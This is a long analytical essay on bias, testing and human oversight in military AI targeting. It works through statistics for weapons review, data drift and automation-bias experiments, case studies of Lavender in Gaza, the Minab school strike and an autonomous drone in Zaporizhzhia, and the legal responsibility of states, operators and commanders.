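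Congress could make some of the policy harder to change. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

### Bringing bias tests into the review

SIPRI suggests that reviewers check whether the training data represent where the army intends to use a system, and test its outputs for discrimination between demographic groups. For the people counter, the reviewer would need a statement of where and how the army will use it, the miss rate, with its range of uncertainty, for each group and combination, and the record of failures.

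Suppose that in another invented test the counter missed 6 of 120 wheelchair users. The measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. A lawyer who sees only a 5% rate marked as a pass would approve the counter. If the test report also gives the range, the lawyer could ask for a larger test, or allow the army to use the counter only to add people to an analyst's count.

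The review can also limit how autonomous weapons are used. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted thought armies shouldn't use them in populated areas, because the more a place changes, the harder it is to collect data that represent it. A reviewer could make this restriction a condition of approval. Since Article 36 covers study and development, reviewers can raise the problem early, while developers can still collect better data at modest cost.

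Some lawyers might object that this asks a weapons review to do the work of the legal adviser who checks each attack. A rifle works much the same way in every province, so the reviewer can approve it and let the commander decide whether to use it in a particular place. That division makes less sense for a detector, because its error rate depends on the place and the people in it. The commander's adviser can judge one attack but will rarely have footage of 385 local wheelchair users, so unless somebody tests the detector on them beforehand, the adviser will have to guess how often it gets them wrong.

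The reviewers also need skills that many legal offices lack. SIPRI recommends training them about bias and routinely mapping its possible sources during procurement or the review. Some technical experts believe the inner workings of machine-learning systems are too opaque for anyone to audit adequately. Group testing partly avoids this problem because it needs only the software, some footage and a reliable count of who was there. It doesn't avoid the problem for software meant to recognise fighters, because that count is missing.

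### When an update calls for a new test

Retraining can shift errors from one group of people to another without changing the average. Suppose the old version of the counter missed 11 of the 385 wheelchair and crutch users in the test, or 2.9%, and the new version also misses 11. If the old version found nine of the people the new one misses, and all nine use crutches, the update has created a new fault. Testers can find this by running both versions on the same footage and looking at everyone whom only one version missed. They also need some new footage each time, because a supplier who learns which images caused failures can tune the software to those images.

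The US directive requires new testing after changes to a system, including those that result from machine learning. A substantial change in an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or place of use can also send it back to senior officials for another review. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method but doesn't list such changes, so states have to decide how much a weapon's software can change before the weapon counts as new.

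A full legal review after every update would be unworkable for software that changes monthly, and might discourage suppliers from correcting known faults. A more practical approval would state the place, population, permitted use and error limits at the outset. Any retraining, new camera or change of threshold would then require repeating the group tests. The lawyers would reopen the review if a result fell outside the limits, or if the army wanted to use the software in another place or for another purpose, such as nominating targets instead of counting people.

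This works only if the army knows that the software has changed. The White House memorandum helps by directing agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Changes can also come from inside the army. SIPRI warns that a system that learns from its users' choices may take on one user's preferences, so two copies that passed the same test could behave differently a few months later. The army should either test such a system on a fixed schedule as well as after each release, or switch the learning off.

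### What a pass can't show about a new town

Suppose the counter passes in each of five towns, with 385 people from every group in every town. The test covers many people but only five towns. Even if the team had picked those towns at random from the whole region, the counter could still fail in up to 45% of the region's towns, at 95% confidence. As in the calculation for rare failures, a counter that failed in 45% of towns would have about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of passing in all five. To lower the 45% limit to 10%, the team would need passes in 29 towns.

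In practice, testers rarely choose the towns at random. They use towns they have footage of, which tend to be places that their own side controls or that resemble the training data. The calculation doesn't cover a town in another country, or the same five towns after half the residents have fled and others have moved in. Developers can make the test more realistic by leaving whole towns out of the training data and testing only on those, but only with towns they have already filmed.

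A short local trial before use is therefore more useful than another thousand examples from the original towns. Analysts could count the people in a few hundred recent images of the new town by hand and compare their totals for each group with the software's. If the army lacks such images or the time to check them, it has no measured error rate for that town, and the commander should treat the software's count as an untested estimate.

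## Human checks in use, and what happened in Gaza, Minab and Zaporizhzhia

A local trial shows an army how well its people-counting system works in a new town that week. A month later, displaced families may be living in a factory, the drones may be flying higher, and the map of hospitals may be wrong. Somebody has to keep checking for as long as the system is in use, which means updating records, watching for data drift, comparing sources, and giving reviewers enough time to disagree with the software.

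### Records that expire

Suppose a target database lists 10,000 buildings and 1% of them change function each year (invented numbers). If nobody updates the entries for ten years, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of them will be wrong, or about 960 buildings. If analysts check every building once a year, no more than about 100 will be wrong at any time. At half an hour per building, the yearly check takes 5,000 hours, a year's work for about three full-time analysts.

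The date on a record can mislead because it may be the day someone last edited the entry, the day a satellite took the picture, or the day an analyst last compared the entry with a picture. Only the last is evidence that the entry was right, so the software should use that one. Once that date is older than a set limit, the software can take the building off the strike list until an analyst confirms the entry again.

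A warning that officers can click past is a weaker safeguard, partly because most such warnings turn out to be false alarms. Suppose 600 of 1,000 proposed targets were last confirmed long ago, and ten of those 600 buildings have since changed use. Only one warning in sixty would point to a real error, and busy staff would soon learn to dismiss them all. Software could compare the 600 entries with commercial maps and business listings. If it found 40 conflicts, including eight of the ten real changes, analysts could check those 40 first. They would still have to check the other 560, because the remaining two changes would be among them.

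### Watching for data drift

Data drift affects the model instead of the records. One way to detect it is to compare what the cameras see now with what they saw in the tests. Banks do this for credit scores with the population stability index, which adds up, over all categories,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 70% of the test images for the people counter showed streets, 20% markets and 10% tents. Now the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The index is

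(−0.3) × ln(0.4/0.7) + 0 + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.17 + 0.42 = 0.58.

Anything above 0.25 is a major shift by a common rule of thumb, so the team should retest the counter on pictures of tents.

An AI system's accuracy can depend heavily on conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The current software is probably much better, but an army would still want to know how well it works in snow before using it in winter.

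The index measures changes in the footage, so it can miss a rise in errors. If farmers start carrying rifles at night to guard their animals, the footage will look much like earlier footage of armed men, and the index will hardly change. But a threat detector that treats rifles as a sign of hostility will be wrong more often.

Analysts therefore also need to check a sample of the results by hand. Suppose the counter missed 3% of people in its tests. If analysts check 200 people a week, they would expect about six misses. Investigating whenever they find 12 or more would lead to about one false alarm a year. If the true miss rate rose to 8%, they would have an 88% chance of noticing in the first week. They should run a separate count for wheelchair and crutch users.

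For software that identifies fighters, the army has to look for other evidence, such as what troops find when they reach a place the software flagged.

### When three approvals rest on one source

A second source, like a second detector, helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If it copied the first, their agreement will make a mistake look more reliable.

This kind of copying is easy to overlook in a headquarters. An analyst selects a building from a database, a planner draws up coordinates from the same entry, and a lawyer reviews the planner's package. All three people have approved the target based on a single database entry. To add a second source, one of them would have to open a recent satellite image, read a local business directory or ask someone who knows the town.

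Reviewers also need time. If 1,000 targets each need a 15-minute check, the work takes 250 hours, or ten hours for 25 analysts. A headquarters with enough analysts can therefore check and attack all 1,000 in a day. It can also do most of the checking for buildings before the war. Analysts have to check a moving vehicle in the minutes before the attack, and if they don't have enough time, the army has to choose between fewer attacks and weaker checks.

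### Experiments on automation bias

Time to review is of little use if reviewers won't contradict the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some students had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were reliable.

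*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on decisions to kill, with more than 500 participants. Participants watched a quick series of aerial images, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as civilians or enemies. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it showed civilians or enemies. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, harmed by drone strikes.

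When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in most cases. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about half of their final ones were. The participants weren't trained analysts and no lives depended on their answers, so the exact figures may not apply to a real headquarters. But many participants gave up their answer even though they had committed to it before they heard the robot's. Asking military analysts to decide first, a popular safeguard, may therefore not be enough.

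*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. In a national security scenario, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also relied more on an aid that the researchers had described as highly competent. A short course that gives officers only a little knowledge of AI, along with a supplier's claims about its system, could therefore increase overreliance.

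In three other experiments, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had just made them wary.

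The second experiment concerned ordinary administration, but its result is worrying for targeting. If a reviewer rejects weak recommendations about people like himself but accepts equally weak ones about a minority he distrusts, his review adds bias to the system instead of removing it.

An army can measure how its reviewers behave. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to test whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could insert false recommendations during exercises, such as a hospital listed as a barracks, and count how many its reviewers reject. If the software makes 100 errors, and reviewers notice 60 but defer to the software in two-thirds of those cases, they will stop only 20. Commanders who know that figure can't treat human approval as proof that a target is valid.

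### Gaza: the Lavender system

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a machine-learning system called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and searched for people who resembled them, for example by often changing phones or addresses.

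According to the officers, Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and the army relied on it heavily in the first weeks of the war. The army approved wider use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were right. One officer said that he had "zero added value as a human" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles.

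The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore agree that a system of this kind exists, but they disagree about what it does and how carefully people check its output. The *Guardian* published the officers' testimony on the same day, but Abraham had shared it with the newspaper, so its report isn't independent confirmation. A recorded talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 gives somewhat better support for part of the story. In it, a colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that found new members of Hamas by their similarity to known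 ones. He said the army had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The talk makes it hard to accept a flat denial that such tools exist, but it doesn't confirm the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate or the 20 seconds.

### What a 10% error rate would mean

If one flagged person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 names would contain

0.1 × 37,000 = 3,700

people who should not have been on it. The figure can't mean that the system wrongly flagged 10% of civilians. Gaza had roughly half a million adult men, and 10% of them would be about 50,000, more than the whole list.

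The figure of 3,700 is not a count of deaths either, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the people on the list its forces attacked. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people's homes. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a claim the military also disputed.

If staff checked a sample of 300 names and found 30 errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,200 people. An average of 10% can also hide a higher rate among people with lower scores. Suppose the software wrongly flagged 5% of the 10,000 highest-scoring people and 12% of the other 27,000. The average is still about 10%, but each time commanders lower the threshold to get more names, they add people the software wrongly flags more often. One of Abraham's sources said the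 number of targets kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative.

At 20 seconds each, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours, or about a month for 20 people working ten hours a day. An army at war could have spared those people. But ten minutes would probably not have been enough if the reviewer saw only the data the software had used to produce the score.

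The check the officer described could catch only one type of error, a woman on the list. It couldn't catch a man who had inherited a militant's phone or shared a militant's name, which the officers also mentioned as sources of mistakes.

Better labelling might have caught more errors. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to select civilians. The developers could have written a definition of "militant" and had a second group of labellers apply it without seeing the first group's answers. That could have exposed the problem before anyone used the list. Testers could also have reported the error rate separately for each range of scores and for groups such as police officers and rescue workers. The case for these measures does not depend on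 the officers' account of the 20-second checks.

### Minab: a false record and several missed chances

Much more is known about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, which missiles hit during morning lessons on 28 February 2026. The fragments and video match the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was using in that war. President Trump at first blamed Iran. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military inquiry had concluded by 11 March that the United States was responsible.

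According to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the wall between the school and the naval base was built in 2015, and the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says the school had brightly painted walls, a playground and a sports field marked on the asphalt. Air Force Times cites a Reuters investigation that found the school was active on social media and had its own website.

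The death toll is less certain. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, cites a count by Minab's prosecutor of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* treats this as the total, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) treats it as the number of children and adds 14 teachers. Published totals therefore range from 156 to 182. The lower figures are probably more reliable, because they come with a breakdown and nearly agree. They also fit the United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission's total of at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, leaving at least 156 in Minab.

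Most of what is known about what went wrong inside the US military comes from anonymous officials. The analyst's 2019 note never reached the main target database, where the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the main one. The main database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

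Old pictures can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and entrances were there by 2016. If both reports are right, even the outdated picture showed a building separate from the base, and someone either didn't look closely or didn't change the entry. A rule that only required newer pictures might have failed too.

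Officers had other chances to catch the mistake. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official who said that nobody necessarily reviews a listed target again until commanders consider striking it. Albergotti writes that reviewers normally look over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something looks odd they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It isn't known whether anyone asked for it. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether commanders used it.

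Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have revealed that the label was wrong. The label, the coordinates and the legal approval all depended on the same database entry.

Missiles hit the school compound three times. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the missiles or whether the force had programmed all three in advance. If there was time to check an image of the site after the first missile, pausing to do so could have saved many of the children, even though every earlier check had failed.

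### Did the software warn them?

A commander might reasonably expect a modern targeting system such as Maven to flag a record this old. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform gave repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency", The New Arab reports. In CNN's report, carried by Egypt Independent, the sources describe a rush to provide targets at the start of the war and say that the decision to ignore the alerts contributed directly to the strike.

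The alerts were plausibly in Maven, but these accounts don't establish that. The former defence official quoted by Reader Supported News says that analysts build target databases on Maven, and Bloomberg's September account also names the system. The military hasn't published its findings, so outsiders can't check who saw what on their screens.

If CNN's sources are right, the software worked as intended and people overrode it. The failure then looks more like a problem of too many warnings than automation bias, because the officers disregarded the machine instead of trusting it too much. The New Arab reports that analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began, which suggests that many entries carried the same alert. If the system had removed unconfirmed buildings from the list, commanders would have had to choose between waiting and attacking fewer places.

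### Fewer people to raise doubts

The US military had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Its programme for limiting civilian harm, formalised in 2022, had about 200 people, around 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites ProPublica, reports that the programme now exists mostly on paper. At Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, a team of ten had shrunk to one person, and the command restored only a few posts for the war.

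Much of this comes from Bryant, a former specialist at the centre who lost his job in the cuts. He therefore has a motive to stress their effects, but he also knew the work. It is impossible to say whether a full team would have noticed the school. Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets in a day, but they could have spent the previous months checking buildings next to known bases against maps and school websites, and Minab would have been an obvious candidate.

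### Intelligence failure or over-reliance on AI?

Albergotti's sources blame ordinary intelligence work. They say the base was a fixed target that analysts had put on a list long before, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. According to Just Security, officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack didn't necessarily involve the part of Maven that uses Claude. A similar mistake, made without any AI, led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

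Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would probably not have made the error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. That depends on what the AI could consult. A language model that reads only the target database will still classify the building as part of a base, but one that also searches business listings might well flag the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps.

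Critics of military AI are more concerned about speed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told him that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

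Just Security suggests that if Maven took over the DIA's old labels without checking them, it may have given an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a building ranked and matched with a suitable missile on a modern screen may not suspect that nobody has corrected its entry for ten years.

The two explanations are compatible. Poor intelligence work explains why the record was wrong, and the pace of the campaign may explain why nobody caught the error. The evidence for poor intelligence work is much stronger, since it comes from satellite images and several groups of officials. The evidence that AI contributed is mostly inference from the campaign's speed. Speed is also a weak excuse, because a school doesn't move and analysts had years to check it. Lawfare similarly blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

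Records from inside the system could settle much of the dispute by showing how the building got onto the day's list, which alerts appeared, and how long each reviewer spent on it. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not released them in mid-September. The closest thing to an official admission came on 19 May, when Central Command's commander, Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

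The UN mission published its own conclusions on 17 September. It found that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also found that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Whether anyone is criminally liable is a separate question from how so many reviews missed the error.

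### Learning nothing while the war goes on

An army that finds a fault in one target should look for the same fault in the others before it attacks them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN, the US military may not have done this. It completed two quick damage assessments within a week, but as of early July it had not ordered the next standard step, in which DIA analysts examine all the available intelligence. Central Command received an outside general's investigation in April but let only a few officers see it while others were still planning strikes.

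CNN's sources give different reasons for the delay. One said the DIA's review couldn't run alongside an independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. The first reason may be legitimate, since investigators don't want witnesses to compare stories. But the army could have kept the interviews secret and still told every targeting team to look for buildings that a wall now separates from a base.

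The simplest remedy available before the war would have been a link between the analyst's tool and the target database, which would have shown the 2019 note to anyone who opened the entry. Requiring a dated confirmation of every target from a second source would probably have worked too. Balanced training data would have made no difference, because even an unbiased model would have passed on the false record. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and fixing that requires changing how people keep and check records.

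### Zaporizhzhia: a drone that nobody could call back

In July 2026, a Russian drone steered by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes the drone as resembling a small model airplane. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to a human operator, so no one could check its actions after launch. It failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near civilians who were sheltering there.

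Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for a new treaty, and his short account draws on a New York Times report from August. He doesn't say what pictures the developers used to train the drone to recognise tanks, how well it did so in tests, or whether Russian forces had any reason to think that the petrol station was supplying troops. He writes that models of this kind learn what a category of target looks like without being trained on images of the particular object they will attack.

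Nothing in the account suggests that the drone mistook the three people for a target. It seems to have hit an obstacle before it reached the tanks, so a more accurate tank detector might not have saved anyone. Suppose that in 100 flights, a drone picks the wrong object once and crashes on the way ten times. A test that measures only recognition would show 99% accuracy and miss most of the danger to people along the route.

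An operator with a video link might have seen the building or the people and turned the drone away. Electronic jamming often cuts such links in Ukraine, which is one reason both sides want drones that can finish an attack alone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that in jammed areas nobody may be able to verify what a drone detected, even afterwards. That also prevents ordinary error monitoring, because if the drones send back no pictures, their makers can't tell whether the software is getting worse over time.

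All the useful checks therefore had to come before launch. Testers could have flown the drone past buildings of the same height with the link switched off. Planners could have asked who shelters near the petrol station and what would happen if the drone came down early, which the duty to verify targets and spare civilians would require anyway. The limits that SIPRI's experts and the Red Cross favour would probably have helped most, because propane tanks at a petrol station in a town are close to civilians and are not military by nature.

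One objection is that such limits would give up a weapon that can get through jamming when nothing else can. The objection has some force for a fuel depot on an isolated base, but the limits would allow that attack. In a town, the attacker can still use a weapon that someone can steer, or wait until the people have left.

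## Who is legally responsible when a biased system causes harm

The operators of the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia had chosen propane tanks as its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths. Probably nobody did, but someone may still be responsible. A state can owe compensation for harm that none of its soldiers meant to cause, but a court can usually convict a soldier of a war crime only if prosecutors prove what he knew and intended. Bias and faulty data make such cases harder to prove because the decisive mistake may be an engineer's choice of training images years before the attack.

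### The state

A state is legally responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in articles it completed in 2001. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including an army, counts as an act of the state. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), attribution therefore doesn't depend on whether a person or a program carried out an attack.

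A claimant doesn't have to show that anyone meant harm, since negligence can be enough to breach the duty to take precautions. Kumar (2026) writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a state that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The United States has often made voluntary payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing.

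The main obstacle is evidence. People whose house was destroyed can photograph the ruins, but without the software or its test results they can't show that a detector fails to detect people like them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state may hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home. There may also be no court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and states are generally immune from suits in one another's courts over what their armed forces do in war.

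The American reading of the law makes a claim even harder to win. According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. A claimant would have to show that this belief was unreasonable, which for a biased system again means finding out which tests the army ran or skipped.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. This would particularly help victims of biased systems, who would have to prove the harm but not explain what went wrong inside a model. States have shown little interest in the idea, and it would not settle whether anyone deserves punishment.

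### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. A person has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

An officer might approve an attack on a hunter because software misclassified the hunter as a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, observe that such an officer intends to strike the person on the screen but relies on faulty intelligence about who that person is. They think the case may depend on whether the mistake was reasonable. At the ICC, even an unreasonable mistake might lead to acquittal, because Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defence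 whenever it removes the required intent or knowledge.

Negligence can breach the duty to take precautions without being a war crime. A conviction requires a guilty mind, and an officer who carelessly failed to check did not know he was attacking a civilian. Kumar notes that a failure to take precautions isn't one of the "grave breaches" that automatically count as war crimes.

A known error rate makes the question of knowledge more complicated. Suppose a system's flags are wrong one time in ten, the rate that Israeli officers gave for Lavender. An operator who approves one name knows there is a 10% chance that the person is a civilian. If the errors are independent, a commander who approves 100 names can be practically certain that at least one is:

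1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 99.997%.

But the commander doesn't know which one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and on that view a commander can be nearly certain about the list without having knowledge about any single strike. A prosecutor could reply that whoever approves the list knows that attacks on civilians will follow in the ordinary course of events. The courts had had no chance to settle this when Marta Bo, an expert in international criminal law, reviewed the subject in 2025, because nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system (Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*).

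Operators also risk taking the blame for other people's decisions. Researchers call this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes it as a particular danger where human approval is a rubber stamp. Bo cites research on aviation, where people continued to hold pilots responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying.

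*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI software tools, makes the sensible point that blame has followed "proximity rather than control" when the accused person lacked the authority, information, tools or time to intervene. An analyst with 20 seconds for each name lacks at least the time. That doesn't excuse an analyst who noticed an error and said nothing, but it should lead investigators to whoever set the pace.

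### Error, recklessness and intent at Minab

Most published legal analyses of the Minab strike agree that it probably broke the law of war. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, concludes that the strike appears to have breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, but that it would be a war crime only if someone intentionally directed it at civilians, with the required knowledge. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, makes the same distinction between a violation and a war crime.

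Lawyers disagree about the many cases between an honest error and a deliberate attack. These include recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The table applies the usual categories to a hypothetical officer who approves an attack on a school.

| What the officer did | State of mind | Breach of precautions? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked recent images and other sources, which all wrongly indicated a barracks | Reasonable error | Probably not | No |
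| Never thought to check the date of the database entry | Negligence | Yes | No |
| Knew the building might well be a school and approved the attack without checking | Recklessness | Yes | Disputed |
| Knew it was a school in ordinary use | Intent | Yes | Yes |

Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness can be enough. She relies partly on the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully". She also cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who gave the example of someone who shells a town despite a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based international law experts said that the strike could be a war crime if the people responsible were reckless.

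*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) challenges the claim that tribunal rulings have made recklessness sufficient under customary law. The US military generally understands "willfully" to mean deliberately. Kumar replies that this reading wouldn't protect anyone from international criminal responsibility. A trial at the ICC is unlikely in any case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so either Iran would have to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, would have to refer the case.

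The stricter view, published in Just Security, is that an error caused by old database entries falls well short of intent. Bo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in her analysis for the Asser Institute. She agrees that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but says that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the planners neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one.

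The evidence supports her argument about recklessness better than her argument about intent. The clues were obvious enough that people should have noticed the school, but they don't show that anyone did. If senior officers decided to ignore alerts about old intelligence, as reported, that would be stronger evidence, because it would show that they knew of a risk.

Even then, much depends on how reliable the alerts were. In the earlier invented example, only one warning in sixty was correct. An officer who dismissed a single warning would have taken a less than 2% risk of approving a wrong target, which a court might not consider high, but an officer who dismissed all 600 could expect to approve about ten wrong targets. Prosecutors would therefore need to know who dismissed the alerts, how many there were and how often such alerts had been right before.

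American military law offers a more realistic route to punishing individuals. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence, even through negligence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. As Just Security explains, they wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

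However, Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, and prosecutors must tie the failure to a specific person. That will be difficult if a dozen people each assumed that someone else had checked the entry, or if the person who should have corrected it was a civilian analyst. Past practice isn't encouraging either. According to Kumar, US inquiries into strikes from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 didn't investigate them as possible war crimes, and the department disciplined people in only a few cases.

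### The commander

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for it like anyone else. Command responsibility applies when a commander instead fails to prevent or punish crimes by his subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, he is responsible only if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures against them.

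Command responsibility looks like a promising answer to bias because the statute's test for military commanders is whether they "should have known", a lower standard than intent. Just Security describes a stricter test, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute applies that wording to civilian superiors.

The larger problem is that Article 28 makes a commander liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If software misidentifies a hunter and the operator honestly trusts it, the operator probably hasn't committed one, and then the commander isn't liable either. A weapon that selects its own targets can't commit the crime itself, because it can't have a guilty mind.

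Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders already have to train their troops, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For an AI system, training would mean testing it rigorously and correcting its errors or biases, and prevention would mean monitoring it and being able to halt it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, since punishing software would serve no purpose.

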